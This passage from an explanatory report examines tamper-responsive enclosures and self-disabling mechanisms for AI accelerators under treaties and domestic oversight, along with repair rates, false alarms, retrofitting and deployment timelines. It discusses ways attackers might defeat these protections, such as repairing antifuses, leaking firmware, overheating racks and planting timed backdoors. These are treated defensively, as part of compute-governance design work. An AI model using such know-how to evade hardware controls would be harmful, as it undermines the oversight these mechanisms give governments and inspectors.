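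Enclosing the whole rack solves that problem because the NVLink switches are then inside the enclosure. But a single break-in then gives the attacker access to 72 accelerators. If any enclosure costs $5,000 to defeat, the attacker pays $5,000 per accelerator for a chip enclosure, $1,250 for a tray and about $69 for a rack. A rack enclosure would have to cost $360,000 to defeat to protect each accelerator as well as a chip enclosure does. A rack also has a larger surface, with more joints, pipes and cables where the designer might have made a mistake.

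Choosing the NIC for the guarantee processor therefore favours a rack-sized enclosure, unless the accelerators encrypt NVLink traffic themselves. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is supposed to provide this encryption. If it proves sound, and the guarantee processor can control which devices receive the keys, tray-sized enclosures would become much more practical.

At the largest scale, the enclosure is a whole building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes this approach to protecting model weights, requiring systems with direct access to a protected model to run in isolated enclaves. A developer can have several enclaves, but each must be inside a single facility, with layers of security that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the inner perimeter. Double doors at the entrances stop people from following an authorised person in, and nobody may be alone in the protected area.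 Even with these measures, the standard requires tamper protection for the accelerators' computing cores and memory, where data has to be unencrypted.

Such a building relies on guards who are loyal to its designer, but under a treaty the guards may work for the state that is trying to cheat. The inspecting side could post its own staff at the doors, but they would have to watch everyone who enters for as long as the agreement lasts. For treaty verification, the building is better used as an extra layer around sealed trays or racks than as a replacement for them.

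### Getting the heat out

A tray with four 1,200-watt accelerators produces 4.8 kilowatts of heat, and the 72 accelerators in a rack produce 86 kilowatts, not counting other components. The enclosure has to let this heat escape while keeping tools out.

One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, leaving the plate and pipes outside. Petrie and Aarne say this layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Suppose the chip gives off its 1,200 watts through 16 square centimetres. A plastic layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would make the chip about 375°C hotter than the plate. A layer a tenth as thick would still add 37°C. A ceramic with a conductivity of 170 would add less than half a degree at the full thickness. The designer therefore couldn't use ordinary flexible-circuit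 plastic foil on this side of the chip, and would need to embed the mesh in ceramic or a similar material.

The enclosure could instead contain both the chip and its cooler, but air cooling would require large openings. If the air warms by 10°C on its way through, the tray needs about 0.4 cubic metres of air a second. At 5 metres a second, that requires an opening of about 800 square centimetres on each side, much bigger than the front of a slim server. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape. However, a foam dense enough to stop a thin flexible probe would also obstruct the air, so the fans would have to work harder.

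Liquid cooling makes this much easier. If the water warms by 10°C, a flow of 7 litres a minute can remove the tray's heat, and that fits through a pipe one centimetre wide at a moderate speed. The opening is about a thousandth the size of the one needed for air. The pipe could have its own protective layer that lets the liquid through. Data centres are already moving towards liquid cooling, as in the NVL72 rack.

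Petrie and Aarne also describe a closed loop, in which the coolant never leaves the enclosure. It would carry heat from the chips to a heat exchanger in the wall, and a second stream of liquid would remove the heat from the other side. This looks like the most secure arrangement because no pipe would lead from the outside to the chips. However, the coolant and probably a pump would be sealed inside with the accelerators, so a pump failure or coolant leak would be another reason to open the enclosure.

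### Repairs

Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of how often hardware fails. The 466 interruptions over 54 days included 47 planned ones, which leaves 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 78% of these, or about 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run used about 16,000 accelerators, so the total operating time was roughly 2,370 accelerator-years:

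327 / 2,370 ≈ 0.14 hardware faults per accelerator per year.

If faults occur independently at this rate, the number of faults in an enclosure depends only on how many accelerators it contains. The building in the last row is assumed to hold 100,000 accelerators.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Hardware faults per year | Chance of a year without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.14 | 87% |
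| Board | 2 | 0.28 | 76% |
| Tray | 4 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Rack | 72 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Building | 100,000 | 13,800 | Practically none |

Sealed racks would be unworkable if they had to be opened after every fault. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 38 faults a day, and an owner who wanted to tamper with the hardware could use any of them as an excuse to open an enclosure.

The real number of openings should be much lower. Many faults disappear after a restart, and technicians can replace a cable or switch outside the enclosure without opening it. Meta also counted interruptions to one job, and the same part may have caused more than one. But Meta attributed more than half of the unexpected interruptions to the accelerators, including their memory, which would be inside any enclosure. The data comes from H100s in 2024. Liquid-cooled racks with more tightly packed chips could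 have quite different failure rates, so a designer should redo the calculation with records from the hardware in question.

Suppose, for illustration, that one fault in ten permanently disables an accelerator. A sealed tray would then lose an accelerator about once every 18 years, and a rack about once a year. The operator could swap the whole tray without opening it, as a bank does with a security module. This wastes up to three working accelerators each time, unless a trusted repair centre can open the tray and reseal it. Inspectors would have to track every tray that leaves, because a laboratory could easily use trays declared faulty to practise attacks on.

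Removing a rack would waste up to 71 working accelerators, so it makes more sense to include spares. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace regions that wear out. With one permanent failure for every ten faults, a rack of 72 accelerators would lose about four over four years. If the operator needed only 65, there would be a 96% chance that enough still worked after four years.

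Those seven spares are about 11% more accelerators than the operator needs. This is well above the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne thought tolerable under regulation, though below the 20% they would accept with high-level political backing. The spares could do useful work until they were needed, which would recover part of the cost. But if every fault were permanent, only about 41 of the 72 accelerators would survive four years, and a permanently sealed rack would make no economic sense. The share of faults that require a replacement is therefore one of the most important numbers for a designer to find out.

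A broken pump, power supply or NVLink switch could stop a large part of the rack even if it has spare accelerators, so these shared parts need duplicates or a place outside the secure boundary. The effect of a failed accelerator also depends on the network's layout. In an NVL72, each accelerator connects to central switches, so the others can continue if one fails. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, and Petrie and Aarne expect a single failed device there to cause significant problems with routing data.

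## Disabling the accelerator when tampering is detected

When the sensors detect a break-in, the device can erase its keys, report the breach or permanently disable the accelerator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from deleting sensitive information to destroying the chip. Engineers use the word "self-destruction" for more than one of these responses. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), for example, uses it to cover wiping secret keys before an attacker can extract them. Wiping the keys may leave the rest of the hardware working, so the accelerator may still be able to train a forbidden model.

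### Erasing keys and reporting the breach

Zeroisation erases the device's cryptographic keys, leaving it unable to sign or decrypt anything. It is quick because the keys are small (an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes).

Data in use is harder to protect, because the accelerator needs the model weights unencrypted while it computes. Overwriting an H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM at its full bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second would take about 27 milliseconds, and the memory would need power throughout. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory chips that destroy their contents whenever the power comes back on. The erasure starts without any outside command, as soon as the memory detects a voltage rising from zero. This would help against an attacker who cuts the power, chills the memory so that it keeps its contents, and tries to read it in another machine. The design is still a research proposal, and it doesn't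 erase anything while the power stays on.

Erasing a key can also disable a device that can't work without it. According to its installation manual, IBM's 4769 security module erases its device key and becomes permanently inoperable if tampering or an accident triggers a sensor. IBM designed the module to need that key, but an ordinary accelerator can work without the guarantee processor's keys.

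Petrie and Aarne also want someone to find out about the breach, so that nobody unknowingly reuses an accelerator that may be compromised. They suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that staff investigate any accelerator that misses one. An attacker can't prevent the alarm by cutting a cable, because a missing signal triggers it. The device would have to sign and number the signals, or the attacker could keep replaying an old one.

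Signals will also go missing for reasons other than tampering. Some of the hardware faults in a data centre, estimated earlier at about 38 a day for 100,000 accelerators, will interrupt them. Staff would need a quick way to tell a failed cable from a breached enclosure, such as requesting a new signed report from the device once it is back online.

Only enforcement requires permanently disabling the accelerator. Domestic oversight and treaty verification need only tamper evidence, though zeroisation also helps by stopping an opened device from signing false statements before the next inspection. Protecting model weights requires zeroisation, erasing the working memory and alerting the owner, but destroying the chip adds little because the thief wants the data.

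Petrie and colleagues also suggest that governments could require a tamper response on exported accelerators, in case an untrusted jurisdiction seizes them. Disabling the chips would also stop the new holder from using them.

### Disabling the chip permanently

In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues favoured methods that are easy to manufacture, hard for an attacker to disable and free of significant new safety hazards. No method clearly meets all three criteria yet.

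One option is to store electric charge and release it into the chip when the sensors detect tampering. The voltage would exceed what the circuits can tolerate and damage them permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because the main chip doesn't have to change. But they give no test results, and it is uncertain which circuits would fail. If the surge destroyed only the parts that supply the chip with power, a well-equipped owner might be able to replace them.

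An antifuse is a tiny component that starts out disconnected and permanently connects when it receives a high voltage. The designer would spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator and design the surrounding circuits, such as those for multiplication, to stop working once the antifuses connect. Small stores of charge nearby would supply the energy to trigger them even if the attacker had cut the power.

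This works only if nobody can reverse the change cheaply. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated focused ion beam could quickly repair antifuses, and leave the question open. The repair time would depend heavily on the number of antifuses. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine can repair one antifuse a minute. A chip with 1,000 antifuses would take about 17 hours, so 100 machines could restore roughly 50,000 chips a year. A chip with a million would take almost two years, so the same machines could restore only about 50 chips a year. An attacker who would accept part of the chip's performance could repair fewer antifuses.

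Heat could destroy the chip more thoroughly. When packaging the chip, the manufacturer would add a material such as nanothermite, which reacts quickly and gives off intense heat. The chip's circuits wouldn't have to change, and the damage would also make the design harder to reverse-engineer. But Petrie and colleagues warn of manufacturing complications and possible safety problems. Each device would be a small fire hazard, and a data centre could have 100,000 of them.

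| Method | Likely reliability | Safety | Readiness | Retrofitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored charge | Uncertain, as the damage may be repairable | Some electrical hazard | Ordinary components, but no test results | Suitable |
| Antifuses | Probably high, if there are very many and nobody can reset them at scale | Little new hazard | The components exist, but the circuits still need to be designed | Unsuitable |
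| Heat-producing material | High, provided it ignites | Fire and handling hazards | Experimental | Possible late in production, difficult for chips already in use |

Antifuses look like the best choice for a new accelerator. Petrie and colleagues cite a 32-kilobit antifuse memory from 2017, but a compact block of memory is much easier to design than a million antifuses scattered among arithmetic circuits. For existing accelerators, damaging the chip with stored charge is probably the most practical option, but someone first needs to test whether the damaged chips can be repaired.

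In the most relevant published demonstration, reported by Moore in *IEEE Spectrum*, a team from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell Technology built a physically unclonable function (PUF) that can destroy itself when someone compromises it. It raises the voltage in the lines leading to the circuits that generate the key. The extra current pushes metal atoms out of place in the longest wires, which breaks them. The voltage also wears out the insulation in the transistors and causes short circuits. Eric Hunt-Schroeder, one of the researchers, was responding to reports that others had cloned a common type of PUF with a scanning electron microscope.

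The team has demonstrated the method in manufactured chips, which is good evidence that a chip can irreversibly destroy the source of its own key. But that source is only a small part of the chip, so disabling an accelerator would also require either damaging its arithmetic circuits or designing it to depend on the key. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days describes the technology as still in development.

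IBM made a coprocessor that could burn fuses and wipe its data when its enclosure detected tampering. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) points out that this protects the keys but doesn't stop attackers from studying the circuits. Attackers often have more than one chip, so they can learn from the ones they destroy. A method for disabling accelerators therefore has to keep working after attackers understand it.

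### Making the firmware unreadable

An enclosure PUF offers a less destructive way to disable an accelerator. The manufacturer would encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware or tuned settings, with a key that only the intact enclosure can produce. If the enclosure were damaged, the accelerator couldn't decrypt this data at the next start, so no mechanism would have to trigger during the tampering itself.

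The weakness is that many accelerators use the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need only one readable copy to unlock all its accelerators, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Secure boot might not help, because the leaked copy could still carry the manufacturer's signature. If an owner paid $10 million for a copy and each unlocked accelerator were worth $30,000, the owner would recover the payment after unlocking about 330 accelerators, not counting the cost of opening them.

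Encrypting the tuned settings would be safer if each chip had different settings, because leaking one chip's settings wouldn't unlock the other chips. But an attacker who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could produce new settings for each chip.

For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift version in which the device wipes its memory and perhaps the code it needs to start. Anyone with a copy of that code and a way to write it back could get the chip working again. Wiping might be enough to deter a company, but it would be weak protection against a state.

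### The race between detection and attack

The response has to finish before the attacker can stop it:

time to detect + time to respond < time the attacker needs.

Suppose a drill advances 10 millimetres a second and has to travel 5 millimetres from the sensor mesh to the first wire that carries the tamper signal. It reaches the wire in half a second, so a sensor that reacts in a millisecond leaves 499 milliseconds for the response. A PUF that takes three seconds to regenerate its key would reveal the damage two and a half seconds too late, so it needs active sensors as well.

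The margin can be much smaller. A laser beam crosses the gap almost instantly, so the sensors have to detect the opening that lets it in. Erasing the working memory also takes longer than erasing a key, so a response fast enough to protect the keys may be too slow to protect the weights.

The sensors also need a battery to keep them running when the machine is unplugged. Otherwise, an owner could take it to a laboratory and open it without triggering the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne would allow the battery to be inside or outside the enclosure. An external battery is easier to replace and saves space, but an attacker can reach it. In the interim report's design, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, which runs on energy stored near the chip.

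Some security modules already disable themselves when they lose battery power. IBM warns that removing battery power from the 4769 makes it permanently inoperable. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, the company's module also decommissions itself if its battery is removed or runs down. If accelerators followed the same rule, spares left in storage would eventually become permanently inoperable as their batteries ran down.

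### The cost of false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and that one enclosure in 1,000 triggers by mistake each year. With one accelerator in each enclosure, the expected loss is:

100,000 / 1,000 = 100 accelerators a year

100 × $30,000 = $3 million a year.

This is 0.1% of the accelerators' total value of $3 billion. Ordinary failures would probably cost far more. If one hardware fault in ten is permanent, as in the earlier repair example, the data centre would lose about 1,380 accelerators a year anyway.

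If each enclosure holds 72 accelerators, there are about 1,389 enclosures and an average of 1.4 false alarms a year. The expected loss is still 100 accelerators a year, but each false alarm destroys 72 accelerators at once, worth $2.16 million. If the alarms are independent, about a quarter of years would have none, and about one in six would have three or more, costing at least $6.5 million. Losing a whole rack would also disrupt a training run more than losing a single accelerator.

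The expected loss stays the same only if a rack, with its larger wall and extra sensors, has no more false alarms than a single-chip enclosure. If its false-alarm rate were 72 times as high, the data centre would lose 7,200 accelerators a year, worth $216 million.

Many enclosures triggering together would be even worse. A cooling failure could heat every enclosure in the building, and a long power cut could drain all their batteries. If such an event had a 1% chance each year of destroying all 100,000 accelerators, the expected loss would be $30 million a year, ten times the loss from isolated alarms. Preventing these shared failures is probably more important than eliminating the last few random alarms.

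Grading the response by severity could help. Thales' module logs a warning for a mild temperature or voltage problem and clears the warning when the problem ends. A more serious problem halts the module, which decommissions itself only if a particular policy is enabled. An accelerator could likewise stop work when it gets too hot, and destroy itself only when another sensor confirms a break-in. For enforcement, the owner must not be able to disable the destructive response, and the designer has to assume that attackers will try to trigger only warnings.

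False alarms do less harm when the response only erases keys, because an authorised party could inspect the device and issue new keys. But that party might also issue keys to a device that an attacker had skilfully modified. IBM's module avoids this risk by having no recovery procedure.

### Could someone use it as a kill switch?

A government may fear that a rival could destroy its accelerators by setting off the tamper response remotely. Petrie and colleagues reply that the tamper circuit would be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. This separation is sensible because the guarantee processor has updatable firmware and communicates with other devices. An attacker might take control of it, and should not then be able to destroy the accelerator.

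The tamper circuit has to send signals to erase the processor's keys and to confirm that the sensors are working, but it doesn't need to accept commands. The drawback of accepting none is that nobody can repair the circuit remotely. A manufacturer that set an alarm threshold too low couldn't correct the mistake with a software update.

Remote software may also be able to change what the sensors measure. Someone who took over a data centre's management system might be able to stop the cooling pumps until the heat set off the tamper response. This would destroy the accelerators even though the tamper circuit never received a command. The interim report says that nobody should be able to trigger the response maliciously at scale, and that designers should make the sensors resistant to such attacks, but it doesn't explain how. The claim that remote triggering is impossible is therefore too strong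 unless the designer also rules out these indirect routes.

Separating the circuits doesn't prevent sabotage in the supply chain. Petrie and Aarne mention that a planted backdoor could work on a timer, which needs no outside connection, so even a completely isolated tamper circuit could destroy thousands of accelerators on the same day.

The best defence, as with the guarantee processor, is a public design and inspections of random samples. A small sample is enough to detect large-scale sabotage. If a saboteur has altered half the devices, a random sample of ten has a 99.9% chance of including at least one altered device. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden receivers, which is harder if the device uses radio sensing, because that requires a receiver.

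Anyone who can reach the enclosure can set off the response deliberately. *Provably safe systems* (2023) acknowledges that destructive elements could be used to deny service, but argues that they generally make physical attacks less rewarding. The added risk is small for a single accelerator, since an intruder could also destroy it with a hammer. The risk is more serious for a rack, where drilling one hole might destroy $2.16 million of hardware.

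The owner might also trigger the response to hide evidence. If zeroisation makes the guarantee processor's logs unreadable, an owner who has broken a rule could drill into the enclosure and blame a faulty sensor. If 100 false alarms are expected each year, the actual number would typically vary by about ten, so ten deliberate triggers would hardly stand out. Inspectors could examine every device that triggers, and require the processors to regularly send encrypted copies of their logs to storage that the owner can't erase.

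The separation also applies only to the tamper circuit. If the guarantee processor enforces an expiring operating licence, the issuer can still stop an accelerator remotely by refusing to renew the licence, although a new one would let the accelerator run again.

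## Adding the mechanism after fabrication or building it in at manufacture

Designers have to build antifuses or an on-chip guarantee processor into an accelerator before it is manufactured, but a treaty signed next year would mostly concern accelerators that already exist. In January 2026, the world's AI chips together had more computing power than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

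Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add flexHEG functions: software, firmware, retrofitted hardware and integrated hardware. Software and firmware are the fastest to deploy, but they rely on the hardware's existing security. New hardware can be much more secure but takes years.

### Four routes, fastest first

The quickest option is software on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators. This software can record how a developer trained a model, and confidential computing can attest that the server loaded the software. It requires no new parts, and the chip designer only has to supply attestation features that are already on sale in H100s and later accelerators. On older chips without these features, nobody could confirm which software was running.

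The software could also limit what developers write. Petrie and Aarne describe a framework that all work on the accelerator would have to go through. It might be adapted from PyTorch, a library many AI developers already use. If developers have to enter the number of layers before training starts, a limit on layers is trivial to check. The framework could also leave out functions that a forbidden workload needs. Honest developers would have to adapt their work to these restrictions, and any code borrowed from PyTorch could contain flaws, because it wasn't written to resist its own users.

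An owner can get around all of this by loading different software, since the accelerator works just as well without the framework. This approach can therefore verify the work an owner chooses to record, but it can't enforce a rule. Petrie and Aarne think it may be enough for domestic oversight, where a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide. For treaties, they see it as a stopgap while better hardware is being developed. It is also a convenient way to develop automated checks that could later run on a guarantee processor.

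Firmware can enforce rules because secure boot stops the owner from replacing it with an unsigned version. A firmware update could make the accelerator stop unless a manufacturer or regulator renews its licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this with verification software, so that an accelerator gets its next licence only if auditors have received evidence that its recent work followed the rules. This would give some control over future use without any new components and is probably the most useful of the quick options.

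Firmware updates need the cooperation of whoever holds the signing key, which isn't always the accelerator's designer because other companies make some of the components and sign their firmware. The owner also has to install the update, and rollback protection can't make them do so. A state that expects a treaty it dislikes could keep its current firmware for as long as the chips last. Even after installation, a skilled attacker might bypass secure boot.

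The cheapest form of firmware metering would use the H100's existing performance counters, with a licence setting the maximum. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the weakest of the proposed metering designs against adversaries, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging.

Retrofitted hardware is a separately made part that technicians add to a finished accelerator or swap for an existing part, such as the network interface card (NIC). Its location determines what it can verify, and it can enforce a rule only if the accelerator can't work without it. Otherwise the owner can unplug it and keep using the accelerator, so it needs an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

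Technicians can retrofit any accelerator if its owner gives them access, regardless of who designed the chip. Petrie and Aarne think this could be especially important for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest products. Data-centre operators have to cooperate, and the makers of replaceable parts may have to as well. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so agreements with a few companies could cover most of it. However, all five are American, and a treaty would also have to cover the other party's data centres.

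Some retrofits would not touch the accelerator. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that, like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, would capture evidence with network taps and check it on separate machines. Simple devices would do the security-critical work of hashing and comparing data, while faster hardware that needs less trust would repeat the computations. Such a system should be much easier to install than a new NIC, but it can't stop an accelerator.

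Integrated hardware is part of the accelerator's chip or board from the start. A guarantee processor on the main chip can read signals that never leave the chip, and an owner would have to alter circuits inside the chip to remove it. The extra circuitry can be small. In Petrie's embedded off-switch design, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, each security block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. However, only the chip's designer can add these blocks, and only to future chips.

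| Route | Choose it when | Can it enforce a rule? | Easiest way for an owner to escape | Whose help it needs | Existing chips it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | An owner wants to prove what it did, and serious physical attacks are unlikely | No | Load other software | The owner; the chip designer only for attestation | Those with confidential computing |
| Signed firmware | Some control is needed soon, and the parties trust the manufacturer | Yes, against owners without advanced tools | Refuse the update, or attack secure boot | Whoever signs the firmware, and the owner | Those with suitable processors, if owners install the update |
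| Retrofitted hardware | A treaty must cover installed chips or several makes | Only if the accelerator depends on the part | Separate the part from the accelerator | Data-centre operators and some component makers | Potentially all those in known data centres |
| Integrated hardware | Enforcement must last, and there are years to prepare | Yes, most reliably | Alter the chip, or use older chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer | None |

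### Separation, diversion and audits

Retrofitted and integrated hardware could both support a full flexHEG, and the choice between them affects almost everything else in the design. A retrofitted guarantee processor has to use connections that technicians can reach, so an attacker can reach them too.

If the owner removes a guarantee processor on a PCIe card during a verification agreement, the signed statements stop and inspectors will ask why. If the card is meant to enforce rules, an overt adversary can remove it, ignore the inspectors, and keep training on the accelerator. Accelerator firmware that runs only while it receives signed permission from the card could prevent this. But only the accelerator's designer can sign that firmware, so a retrofit that enforces rules loses much of the independence that made retrofitting attractive. The alternative is an enclosure that uses stored charge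 to disable the accelerator when someone tries to reach the card.

Accelerators can also disappear between the chip factory and the site where technicians fit the extra parts. If a manufacturer ships two million accelerators a year and 1% go missing on the way, someone gains 20,000 unrestricted chips, more than Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Petrie and Aarne say that retrofitted hardware may need additional supply-chain security. Petrie and colleagues want all relevant parties to be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors. A retrofit would also require monitoring the bare accelerators.

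As a safeguard, the factory could record every chip's public key, and inspectors could check that each key appears in a sealed device within, say, 60 days. They would notice if 20,000 keys were missing, but by then the chips might be in another country. It would be better to fit the parts where the servers are assembled, before the accelerators are sold.

For chips already in use, the count would have to start from old sales and delivery records, which outsiders could not easily check. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. If the true number could be between one and two million, a few tens of thousands of hidden accelerators would not be detectable.

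Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator closes most of this gap, because every accelerator then leaves the factory with one. An enclosure added later still leaves the gap, though fitting it during packaging would shorten the unprotected period.

A retrofitted mechanism is easier to audit, because a rival state only has to examine a small, separate processor. If the designer instead spreads security circuits throughout the accelerator, auditors would have to examine much of a proprietary chip, and the designer would have to repeat the work for each make of accelerator. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest a self-contained block on the main chip, with a public design.

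This works well for verification. Enforcement is harder, because an attacker can also read the public design and focus on attacking that one block. To counter this, the accelerator's other circuits would have to depend on the block in many places, for example through antifuses, and auditors would need to check those places too.

### The time needed for integration

Petrie and Aarne add two periods together. They roughly estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add the mechanism to all leading accelerator designs. They then use data from Epoch AI to estimate that the previous generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches:

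1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years.

The period begins when manufacturers start active work, so it excludes the time needed to persuade them. If they started in January 2027, accelerators without the mechanism would fall behind the frontier between about September 2030 and late 2034. The first period is the less certain one because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne say only that some sources give three years for a major change.

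*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range. Aarne worked on both estimates, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

Petrie and Aarne expect that a firmware update or a retrofit could be deployed within 2 to 4 years if the parts are easy to integrate with current hardware. Comparing this directly with their estimate for building the mechanism in overstates the time saved, because the two estimates end at different points. The first accelerators with the mechanism built in could ship after 1 to 4 years, about as soon as a retrofit would be ready. Retrofitting saves time because technicians can protect existing accelerators instead of waiting for them to become obsolete.

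But that would be a large job. If all 15 million H100 equivalents were H100s, and four shared each enclosure, technicians would have to fit 3.75 million enclosures. At eight hours of labour each, this would take 15,000 people about a year. If the parts for each enclosure cost $5,000, the target Petrie and colleagues set for an early proof of concept, the total would be about $19 billion, or 4% of the value of the accelerators at $30,000 each. The actual number of chips is lower because many are faster than an H100, but a fully secure device would probably cost more than the proof of concept.

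The 2 to 4 year timeline also depends on integration going well. Petrie and Aarne say that if it doesn't, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the mechanism in. The retrofit project would then have used up some of the time available, though its designs and software could still be useful.

### How quickly unprotected chips lose their share

Total computing power is growing so fast that old accelerators soon make up only a small part of it. Suppose every new accelerator carries the mechanism from a certain date, and total computing power grows by a factor of g each year. If no old accelerators retire, the unprotected share after n years is

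1 / g^n.

Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year for installed Nvidia computing power. The most recent figure, reported by Epoch AI's *AI chips* in October 2026, is slightly higher, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It measures growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rather than the installed total, but the total will approach the same growth rate if sales keep growing steadily.

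| Growth in total computing power | Unprotected after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times a year | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.5 times a year, but 10% of new computing power lacks the mechanism | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| 1.5 times a year | 67% | 44% | 30% |

If the total grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, the old accelerators would fall to about 10% of it after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. These are therefore roughly the shares at which they stop being useful at the frontier in Petrie and Aarne's estimate. If the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would reach the same shares after about 2.5 and 3.5 years, and the full estimate for integration would shrink only slightly, to between 3.5 and 7.5 years.

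A slowdown would make much more difference. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the old accelerators would take 5.5 to 8 years to reach those shares, and the full estimate would become 6.5 to 12 years. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions had been growing about sixfold in 2023, and there is some evidence, though not statistically significant, of further slowing since 2024. Petrie and Aarne say the trend may not continue beyond 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of all electricity.

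Assuming that every new accelerator carries the mechanism is also optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If 10% of new computing power stayed outside the scheme, the unprotected share would never fall below 10%. After three years, more than half of the unprotected computing power would be in new chips.

The old accelerators also remain when their share of the total falls. Epoch AI writes in its notes on chip sales that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Those 2,048 chips equal about 1/7,000 of the January 2026 total. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1% of that total could complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days.

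The falling percentages are therefore reassuring only for a rule that concerns the frontier. A state that wants to be sure nobody gains a large lead may not worry much about accelerators with 6% of the world's computing power. If the state wants to stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, though, those accelerators could be enough to train one, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year.

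If integrated accelerators didn't start shipping until January 2029, unprotected computing power would by then have grown from 15 million H100 equivalents to about 230 million, at a rate of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI finds that a lot of computing power lies outside the top frontier laboratories, so covering only the leading AI companies would leave much of it unprotected. This is a strong reason to put even a modest security block into the chips that companies are designing now.

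### Mixed plans

A designer can use different routes for the two parts of the flexHEG. The guarantee processor could be built into the chip, and technicians could add the enclosure when they assemble the server or after it reaches the data centre. The processor would then have reliable data from the first day. The parties to a verification agreement could start with simple seals and later replace them with a tamper-responsive enclosure, without needing new accelerators.

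For this to work, the chip must have an input for the tamper signal, and it also needs antifuses if the agreement might later require enforcement. Before the enclosure is in place, someone could open the chip and copy its private key. The parties could reduce this risk by having the processor generate a new key after inspectors have watched the enclosure being closed, and accepting only statements signed with that key. This wouldn't help if the attacker had already altered the processor.

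Another plan is to build secure processors into new accelerators and use seals, cameras and network monitoring for old ones. The processors could also block data exchange with unprotected devices, so a developer that wanted to cheat would have to train its model entirely on old hardware, whose share of the total keeps shrinking. This seems to be the most practical arrangement for a treaty in the next few years, as long as both sides can find the old accelerators.

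*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also favours a hybrid, with existing counters for domestic regulation at first and enclosed guarantee processors where more assurance is needed. The temporary system could become permanent, because a regulator that already receives readings from the counters may find it hard to justify the cost of a second system, even if only the second could withstand an attack by a state.

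It is unclear whether industry would build the integrated parts without outside funding. Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and demand for model security to drive much of the development of the key components. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that companies are unlikely to develop the technology themselves and even less likely to do it in time. Both may be right, since customers already pay for encryption and attestation, but few have a commercial reason to pay for a processor that a rival government can audit.

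### A roadmap in four projects

Petrie and Aarne propose a research effort that could go ahead without the accelerator designers. It would start with tamper evidence and a guarantee processor in the NIC, and would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

| Project | What it would produce | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested design based mainly on existing methods | 2–10 person-years |
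| Guarantee processor | An assessment of existing NICs, and an open-source block for future chips | 2–4 person-years for the assessment, 10–40 for the block |
| Accurate compute graph | A language for describing workloads, ways to check the descriptions, and translation tools | About 24 person-years |
| Automated checks | Programs that decide whether a workload follows a rule | 4 person-years for basic checks, at least 10 for advanced ones |

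The estimates add up to between 52 and 92 person-years, or more if the advanced checks prove difficult. A team of 25 could do this in about two to four years. The low end of the budget, near $10 million, looks too small for the full plan. It provides around $190,000 per person-year, which might pay the engineers but would leave little for manufacturing test chips or hiring outside teams to attack them. The high end provides more than $1 million per person-year.

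Each project relies on the results of earlier ones, but the teams wouldn't have to wait for one another. The compute-graph team could start with a commercially available programmable NIC and ignore its security at first. The team working on automated checks could start with PyTorch's existing descriptions of workloads. If the compute graph proved too difficult, Petrie and Aarne would keep the same enclosure and processor and instead use software that tries to recognise forbidden workloads from their general patterns.

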